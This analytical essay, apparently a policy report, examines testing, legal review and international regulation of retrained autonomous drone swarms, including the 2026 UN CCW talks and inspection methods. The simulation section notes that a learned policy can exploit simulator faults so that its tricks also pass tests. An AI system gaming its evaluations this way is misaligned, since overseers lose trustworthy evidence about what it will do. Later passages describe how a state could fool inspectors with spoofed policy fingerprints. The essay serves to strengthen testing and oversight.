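The Army could load several separately trained policies across the swarm, so that one weakness would not affect every drone. But policies trained on the same data may still share that weakness. Testers would also have to check how drones with different policies fly together, since drones can rely too heavily on the partners they trained with.

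### Simulation as test evidence

Simulation is by far the cheapest way to vary the tests. A computer can run a million simulated attacks, including some that nobody could safely stage, such as one beside a crowded market. It can also repeat an attack with one detail changed to show what caused a mistake. For retesting software, the Directive calls for automated tools such as modelling and simulation "whenever feasible".

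A million clean runs would limit the failure rate to three in a million, but only in the simulated world. For real missions, the rate is

$$p_{\text{real}}=(1-q)\,p_{\text{in}}+q\,p_{\text{out}}$$

where $q$ is the share of missions with some important feature that the simulator lacks, $p_{\text{out}}$ is the failure rate on those missions, and $p_{\text{in}}$ is the rate on the rest. If 2% of missions include such a feature, and the swarm fails on half of them, its real failure rate is at least 1%. Another billion simulated runs would not change this figure or reveal it.

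Testing a policy in the simulator that trained it provides particularly weak evidence. If the simulator's designers left out the glare from wet roads, the policy never learned to cope with it, and the test won't include it. Tricks that the policy learned by exploiting faults in the simulator will also work in the test. A second simulator built by a different team can expose some of these tricks, though both teams may have relied on the same mistaken intelligence about the enemy.

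In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us*, a paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, Cummings (2026) argues that self-driving cars needed real-world testing to uncover latent failures, which stay hidden until particular conditions occur. She warns that testing military AI only in simulation could lead to "catastrophic oversights", and recommends that governments invest in physical test ranges and common evaluation methods. She prefers strict testing to an outright ban.

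The comparison with cars probably understates the difficulty. Self-driving cars are driven every day, so their makers can find rare faults in ordinary use, while an attack swarm may sit in storage most of the time. An enemy would also search systematically for the swarm's weaknesses, which no one on the road does to a car.

Simulated failures are more informative than simulated successes. If a retrained policy attacks an ambulance in the simulator, engineers have good reason to hold it back, even if the simulator is crude. If the policy spares every ambulance, they still need real flights, which can also test the simulator. Before the next 50 launches, testers could use the simulator to predict the number of near-collisions. If it predicts three and twelve occur, they have little reason to trust its other results.

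### Legal review under Article 36

Lawyers must decide whether armed forces may use the weapon at all. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires its parties to determine whether the use of a new weapon would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". The United States is not a party, but its own review process predates the treaty. The Directive requires a legal review when the armed forces acquire or modify an autonomous weapon. Few countries are known to conduct such reviews.

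A traditional review deals mainly with the weapon's effects and leaves the choice of targets to the people who use it. An autonomous swarm makes some of those choices itself, so lawyers also need to know how well it distinguishes a tank from a tractor. There is no agreed standard for this, but one proposal is that the weapon should do at least as well as a trained person. For a learned policy, lawyers have to rely on test results for the places where commanders plan to use it.

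Countries that conduct legal reviews of weapons generally treat a modified weapon as new if the change could matter legally, and the International Committee of the Red Cross takes a similar view. Retraining can meet this test even if the weapon's purpose stays the same, because a change in its methods can matter legally. Suppose engineers increase the reward for fast attacks, and the policy learns to strike after one sighting of a vehicle instead of five. The swarm's purpose is still to destroy armoured vehicles, but it will hit more civilian vehicles by mistake.

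A sensible test is whether retraining has changed any fact on which the lawyers relied, such as the rate of mistaken identifications or the time the swarm needs to call off an attack. Under the counter-drone memo, lawyers are asked to finish their review within ten days of receiving the necessary information, ExecutiveGov reports. That would be fast enough for monthly updates, but not for the same-day retraining that DARPA hopes to achieve. For daily updates, lawyers would have to approve a range of acceptable results in advance and let testers confirm that each version stays within it.

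A swarm that kept learning during missions would be much harder to review. Before launch, lawyers would have to consider everything it might learn, which is probably impossible unless engineers restrict the learning tightly. Many legal scholars therefore favour repeated reviews after deployment. These can catch a gradual decline, but only after the swarm has acted on what it learned. This delay may be acceptable if the drones are learning to save battery power, but it is very hard to defend if they are learning which vehicles to attack.

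### A procedure for retrained versions

The Army could still retrain its swarm responsibly, starting with a record of the reward, simulator, data and random starting point behind every version, including the rejected ones. Reviewers could then see, for example, that someone had halved the collision penalty or that a version was the twentieth attempt. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes a partial precedent, a September 2026 instruction that requires software teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. Storing the records costs little, but they need expensive protection because a spy who stole the policy and its simulator could practise against the swarm. A reward also does not reveal what a policy learned, so the records can guide the tests but not replace them.

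The approved policy should stay frozen, including during flight, and each drone would check before take-off that it carried the right file. The test results would then apply to the policy in use, and a commander could return to the previous version if an update went badly. However, the swarm would repeat a known mistake until the next version was ready, so freezing is practical only if testing is quick.

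A separate team should write the test scenarios, keep some of them secret so that engineers cannot train on them, and run the old and new versions through the same set. Suppose the old version fails 200 of 10,000 simulated scenarios and the new one fails 80. The new version is better on average, but it may have corrected 160 old failures and introduced 40 new ones. If most of the new failures involve ambulances, the Army should reject the new version. A second team with its own simulator is expensive, and developers may complain that outsiders misunderstand their system. The secret scenarios also become less useful as developers learn the results, so the team would have to keep writing more.

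Limits on area and time reduce the harm from faults that the tests miss. If one civilian vehicle enters each square kilometre every ten minutes, the swarm will encounter about eight during a 20-minute search of 4 square kilometres, but only one during a ten-minute search of a single square kilometre. Run-time assurance can enforce the boundary, but targets that leave the area escape. The limits also do not improve the swarm's choices within the area.

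After each mission, analysts need flight logs that show which software version each drone ran, what it detected and with what confidence, and what it did. Fifty drones flying for 20 minutes can record almost 17 hours of video, so software would have to pick out the moments worth checking. A drone that explodes would have to transmit a short summary before exploding, and commanders may object that the transmission can reveal its position.

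The original approval should also state which changes will reopen it. A new reward, target type, sensor or kind of terrain would always do so, as would any reduction in human involvement or a failure in one of a few critical scenarios, such as a crew trying to surrender. For other retraining, officials could limit how often the new version makes a different choice from the approved one, say to 2% of scenarios. They should compare each new version with the approved one, not only with last month's, because twelve monthly updates that each change 2% of choices could together change up to 24% within a year.

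Any such number is arbitrary, and engineers will learn to stay just below it. It could also delay a good update, since a version that corrects many mistakes must choose differently from the old one in many cases. But "substantially differ" is also a threshold, and outsiders cannot check how officials apply it.

A retrained version could be used before testing is finished. The counter-drone memo allows conditional or time-limited approvals when tests indicate a low or manageable risk, and the Army could adapt this for its swarm. At first, an operator would approve every target, or the drones would fly only where there is no civilian traffic. Officials would relax these conditions as the swarm completed more launches without problems. Under heavy jamming, the operator could not approve targets, so the units that most need the new version might wait longest for it.

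## UN negotiations and proposals for rules on learned weapons

American officials decide when a retrained weapon needs new tests, and other countries have no say. Governments have been discussing common rules in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This 1980 treaty restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately, and has protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so one objection can stop a proposal.

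In September 2026 a group of government experts agreed on elements of possible rules for autonomous weapons. In November the member states set a two-year period for developing an international instrument, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. Learned weapons will make any agreement hard to enforce, because retraining can change how a swarm behaves without changing anything an inspector could see from the outside.

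### The text of September 2026

The experts had 30 days of formal meetings over three years to draft elements for a possible treaty or voluntary code. They finished in the early hours of 5 September, after a day of closed talks. The UN did not publish the text immediately, according to Watson's *Uno erzielt Fortschritt bei Einschränkung von «Killer-Robotern»* (2026). The fullest accounts come from the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, and from campaigners who followed the talks.

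The definition went through several drafts. A December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. In a United Nations transcript from the last day, the chair explains that only a system's capability counts, whatever its designers intended. A drone with software like Scaleout's would therefore fall under the definition even when its users had set it to wait for approval. The definition would apply whether the capability came from training or from a programmer.

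One dispute concerned the definition's exclusion of weapons that people send against a "specific group of targets". Pakistan saw a loophole, according to OhmyNews' *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다* (2026), an eyewitness account by a South Korean campaigner. If the "group" could be everyone in uniform or carrying a weapon, a machine that picked its own victims would fall outside the definition. The wording stayed, but the chair put on record that people must have determined the group, for example by identifying a particular formation. A general class of targets does not qualify. The US Directive draws much the same line. The chair's explanation narrows the loophole, although a government could give it less weight than the text.

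The text requires "control and human judgment". Whatever form the control takes, people must judge which measures they need to comply with the laws of war, and then carry them out. This suits a swarm whose drones nobody can steer individually, because people can take many of those measures before launch. But the text sets no minimum level of control, and Türkiye stated for the record that it sees no duty to keep a weapon under constant direct control.

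Human Rights Watch (2026) welcomed two further measures in a draft from the final week: assurances that only a human can change a weapon's targets and mission parameters, and a way to deactivate the weapon. Türkiye's statement, made hours before the text was adopted without a vote, still referred to mission parameters that a human has authorised, so the first measure probably survived in some form. That measure would stop a swarm from adding new types of vehicle to its own target list, but retraining could still make the swarm quicker to attack the types already on it.

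The text became much weaker on predictability. The July draft required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that the final version contains none of these terms. In a United Nations transcript from 3 September, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair acknowledged that some delegations had objected that these were not agreed terms in the laws of war and had no shared interpretation.

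In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, the chair later summarised the remaining requirement that people be able to understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. An armed force could try to meet this requirement for a learned swarm with test results. A requirement for explainability would have demanded more, perhaps including the reason for a particular attack, which engineers often cannot extract from a neural network. The July draft also prohibited using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. Human Rights Watch reports that the final text still restricts systems that cannot comply with the laws of war, so this prohibition may have survived.

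The experts discussed legal reviews of modified weapons but did not settle whether retraining requires one. According to another United Nations transcript, Peru's delegate said the draft of 3 September provided for legal reviews of substantive modifications to existing weapons. In the same draft, the chair used "material" throughout because he considered words like "substantially" too ambiguous. Neither word makes clear whether new network settings are a large enough change, and US rules also leave this open. The chair's summary of the final text mentions no separate rule for weapons that keep learning in use.

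Limits on area, time and number are similarly vague. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the group called on states in 2023 to limit the targets, duration and scope of operations. The chair said that part of the September draft essentially followed the group's 2023 report. Neither his summary of the final text nor Human Rights Watch's mentions a maximum area, flight time or number of weapons. OhmyNews reports that negotiators in closed talks deleted or weakened much of the detail on human control, which may include these limits.

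### What changed in the last days

Human Rights Watch blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States" for weakening provisions that had wide support. Besides the four terms on predictability, the text lost its references to ethics and to design and development, and its scope narrowed from international law as a whole to the laws of war. Human Rights Watch does not attribute individual deletions to either country. Austria's delegate also complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

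For learned swarms, the loss of "design and development" matters most, because developers choose the reward and build the simulator at that stage.

OhmyNews reports that the United States, supported by Britain, Israel, Japan and South Korea, wanted "control" to come before "human judgment" in the text. Egypt objected that this could let a state comply merely by fitting a safety device to the machine. Ireland, Norway, Pakistan, Brazil and China preferred to put judgment first. The United States got its word order, but Ireland and Norway secured a sentence requiring people to judge which measures are necessary, which addresses much of Egypt's objection.

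The chair removed a proposed ban on making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war, because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language and he feared that "should" would weaken existing duties.

Campaigners criticised the weakening of the text but still saw value in it. Nicole van Rooijen, who directs the coalition Stop Killer Robots, called the renewed commitment to human control the decisive point, and Human Rights Watch considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. The OhmyNews writer was more pessimistic, arguing that without traceability nobody could hold anyone responsible for a wrongful attack. That overstates the problem, because states can still keep flight logs and other laws may require them, although a traceability requirement in the text would have made it harder for states to avoid keeping such records.

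### The November decision

The Convention's five-yearly review conference ran from 16 November until early on Saturday the 21st. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters.

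*UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that, under the compromise, a group of experts will develop an instrument within two years and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. The mandate uses a weaker verb than "negotiate" because some delegations would not accept that word, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The conference president said the work would clarify which weapons the laws of war allow states to prohibit and which they can regulate, so much of the rules' content is also undecided.

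Many had wanted a faster process. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked for a finished treaty by the end of 2026. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that the Red Cross wanted states to draft binding rules within a year. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Amnesty International, Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch called for a one-year mandate to negotiate such rules. Russia had said before the conference that the expert group should remain a forum for discussion.

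Russia led the opposition and stalled from the first day, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report that relays The Guardian's reporting. Diplomats told The Guardian that the Americans had looked for wording everyone could accept. China and Iran said they supported a new protocol or would accept one. The report is inconsistent about Europe, since it counts European states among the supporters but lists Britain, France and Germany among those that preferred a non-binding agreement.

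The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and noted that in October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had supported a call to negotiate an instrument. Supporters of a treaty could leave the consensus process, as states did when they banned cluster munitions in 2008. That would remove Russia's veto, but a treaty without the main military powers would not bind many of the countries most likely to field large swarms.

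### The reasons behind the positions

The Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. It would allow the rest to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, military radars and warships. A tank is much less likely to change status between launch and impact than a civilian bus, which can be a lawful target while it carries troops but not after it goes back to carrying passengers.

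The Red Cross argues that autonomous weapons that target people would seriously endanger civilians, the wounded or soldiers trying to surrender in almost any realistic battle. It also expects the weapons to spread to police forces, criminals and terrorists. Its proposed rule would deprive armies of a useful military capability, because they could not let drones like Swarmer's pick out soldiers in a trench by themselves. Some danger to people would remain, because a weapon could still attack a tank as a military object while its crew was trying to surrender.

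Russia considers existing law fully applicable and sees no convincing argument for further restrictions. It accepts human control but wants each state to decide its form. The strongest point in Russia's favour is that the laws of war already bind anyone who uses a weapon, whatever software it runs. But they don't specify how often a recogniser may be wrong or how much testing a newly trained policy needs. Austria warned that national interpretations could multiply and undermine the law.

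Russia also argues that autonomous weapons can significantly reduce harm. This is plausible in some cases, since a drone that recognises an ambulance could break off its attack even when jamming has cut it off from its operator. However, the Russian delegate gave no figures, and a lower error rate may not mean fewer victims if the number of attacks rises. For example, if human pilots hit the wrong vehicle in 4% of 100 attacks, they make four mistakes. If autonomous drones halve that rate but are cheap enough for 300 attacks, they make six. The possible reduction in harm is a good reason to permit drones that pass demanding tests, but it does not show that states can do without common rules.

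### A proposal aimed at machine learning

The UN definition treats learned and programmed weapons alike. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, argue for a separate category. The team, from Harvard and the US Army War College, would give a weapon extra scrutiny if it meets two conditions:

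- It cannot work without machine learning, and this brings risks such as mistaken targets, unpredictable escalation or failure in unfamiliar surroundings.
- At least one learned function helps to decide or advise on the use of lethal force with some autonomy, whether or not a human supervises it.

These conditions would cover the ALMA drone in Sweden, because its trained recogniser helped it to choose a target. They would not cover armed drones that used the hand-designed tactics of Beihang's simulated hawks and had no learned parts. A swarm with a trained recogniser and hand-designed tactics would be in the same category as one that had learned both. That makes sense for deciding which weapons to examine, since a recogniser's mistakes can also kill people, but testers would still need to distinguish the two kinds of swarm.

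Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that retraining can make a weapon worse in conditions where it isn't tested. For example, a weapon may learn from many kinds of terrain but be tested only in temperate Europe. If engineers keep adjusting it to do well there, its performance in the tropics can decline without anyone noticing. They also fear that commanders will trust faulty advice, that opaque systems will make it hard to tell who is responsible, and that rival states will race to deploy weapons they have not tested properly. They expect damage to civilian science too, as governments restrict publications and travel or draw university researchers into military work.

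They make five recommendations. States should ban AI from nuclear launch decisions and ban "AI generals" that give orders to soldiers. They should clarify when civilian data centres, models and researchers become lawful military targets. Universities and companies should publish boundaries between their civilian and military work. The recommendation most relevant to swarms is to create a voluntary international body that would set and regularly revise standards for testing AI weapons. The standards could limit how far performance may drop in unfamiliar conditions, and would give more weight to how a weapon performs in reality than to whether anyone can interpret its network.

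A standing body could keep up with monthly software changes far better than a treaty that takes years to amend. States might also join more readily, because their own staff would test their weapons and they would not have to reveal sensitive details. But this arrangement also makes the standards hard to enforce. Simmons-Edler and colleagues suggest that the body could coordinate audits and verify compliance, but they do not explain how auditors would do this without the details governments withhold. They criticise the US Directive for not defining a "substantial" update, but leave that definition to the new body.

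### What an outside inspector could establish

Suppose a treaty allowed a foreign inspector to visit a base that stores 50 attack drones. She could not tell by watching them fly whether their tactics were learned or programmed, because both kinds of swarm can behave identically in every test she sees.

Reading the software would help more, since an expert can usually recognise a neural network. But the drones may use one only to identify vehicles, so the expert would have to trace whether its output only labels images or also steers the group. Engineers could disguise a learned tactic by running the trained policy through thousands of situations and recording its choices as ordinary "if–then" rules, which would look handwritten. They can also write a formula that ranks targets and use training to set its weights.

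Checking for retraining seems easier, because computers can produce a fingerprint of any file:

$$h=H(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the policy's settings and $H$ is a hash function, a standard calculation that turns a file into a short number. In practice, changing any setting changes the fingerprint $h$, and nobody can reconstruct a large policy from it. A state could hand over the fingerprint when it approves the swarm, and the inspector could later compare it with the fingerprint on each drone without seeing the policy.

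This check is weak because the drone's own computer calculates the fingerprint. A cheating state could program it to return the original fingerprint every time. The inspector could prevent this by choosing a fresh random number $r$ and asking for $H(r,\theta)$, which the drone can calculate only if it has access to the approved policy. But the drone could store that policy for inspections and fly with another. A policy as small as the one Batra and colleagues flew takes about 4 kilobytes, at four bytes per setting, so a spare copy would need almost no space.

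Special hardware that runs only approved files would make cheating harder, provided the inspector could trust the hardware and nobody replaced it. Even then, the inspector would learn only which policy was on the drones that day. Engineers on the American fighter programme could swap agents within minutes. The inspector also couldn't tell from a changed fingerprint whether engineers had corrected a harmless fault or taught the swarm a new way to attack.

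To find that out, the inspector would have to test the policy, and states have a good reason to refuse, because an enemy who obtained a copy could practise against it. Türkiye stated in September that nothing in the experts' report should require states to share source code or training data. None of the approaches on offer overcomes this:

| Approach | Could an outsider tell a learned swarm from a programmed one? | Could an outsider confirm that nobody has retrained it? |
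|---|---|---|
| The September 2026 text | No, but the definition covers both | No; the chair's summary mentions no inspections |
| The Red Cross proposal | No, but its prohibitions cover both | No |
| Existing law alone | No; each state reviews its own weapons | No |
| Simmons-Edler and colleagues | Only with access to the software, which the proposal leaves to each government | Only if governments gave auditors far more access |

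### Rules that an outsider could check

The Red Cross proposal has an advantage here because its main prohibitions do not depend on how a weapon acquired its behaviour. An inspector would have to establish only whether a swarm attacked people autonomously, not whether it had learned to do so. Wreckage, video and witnesses can show that a drone struck a person or a bus, but they rarely show whether a human chose the target. This is one reason claims like the one about Chasiv Yar are hard to confirm.

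Physical limits are easier to verify than software limits. A drone whose battery lasts 20 minutes at 20 metres per second can fly no more than 24 kilometres, whatever its policy has learned, and an inspector can measure the battery. Radar operators can sometimes count the drones in a launch. But if only software keeps a swarm inside 4 square kilometres, an update can remove that limit overnight. Negotiators who want verifiable rules should therefore consider endurance, range and launch size as well as training. These physical limits are crude, because a drone with a short range can still hit the wrong vehicle, and armed forces will resist giving up range they want for lawful attacks.

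States could also agree to keep sealed flight logs and deposit a digital fingerprint of each one soon after a mission. If somebody later alleged an unlawful attack, investigators could open the log and check whether anyone had altered it since the deposit. They could not confirm that the original log was complete or accurate, so the method would work best for governments that already want to investigate their own mistakes.

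A rule may still be worth having even if outsiders cannot verify compliance. Much of the law of war works through military lawyers, training and courts, without inspectors, and a ban on autonomous attacks against people would influence what law-abiding governments buy. It would do less to restrain an arms race, because a government that suspects its rival of secretly retraining a swarm for forbidden attacks has no reliable way to find out and may do the same.
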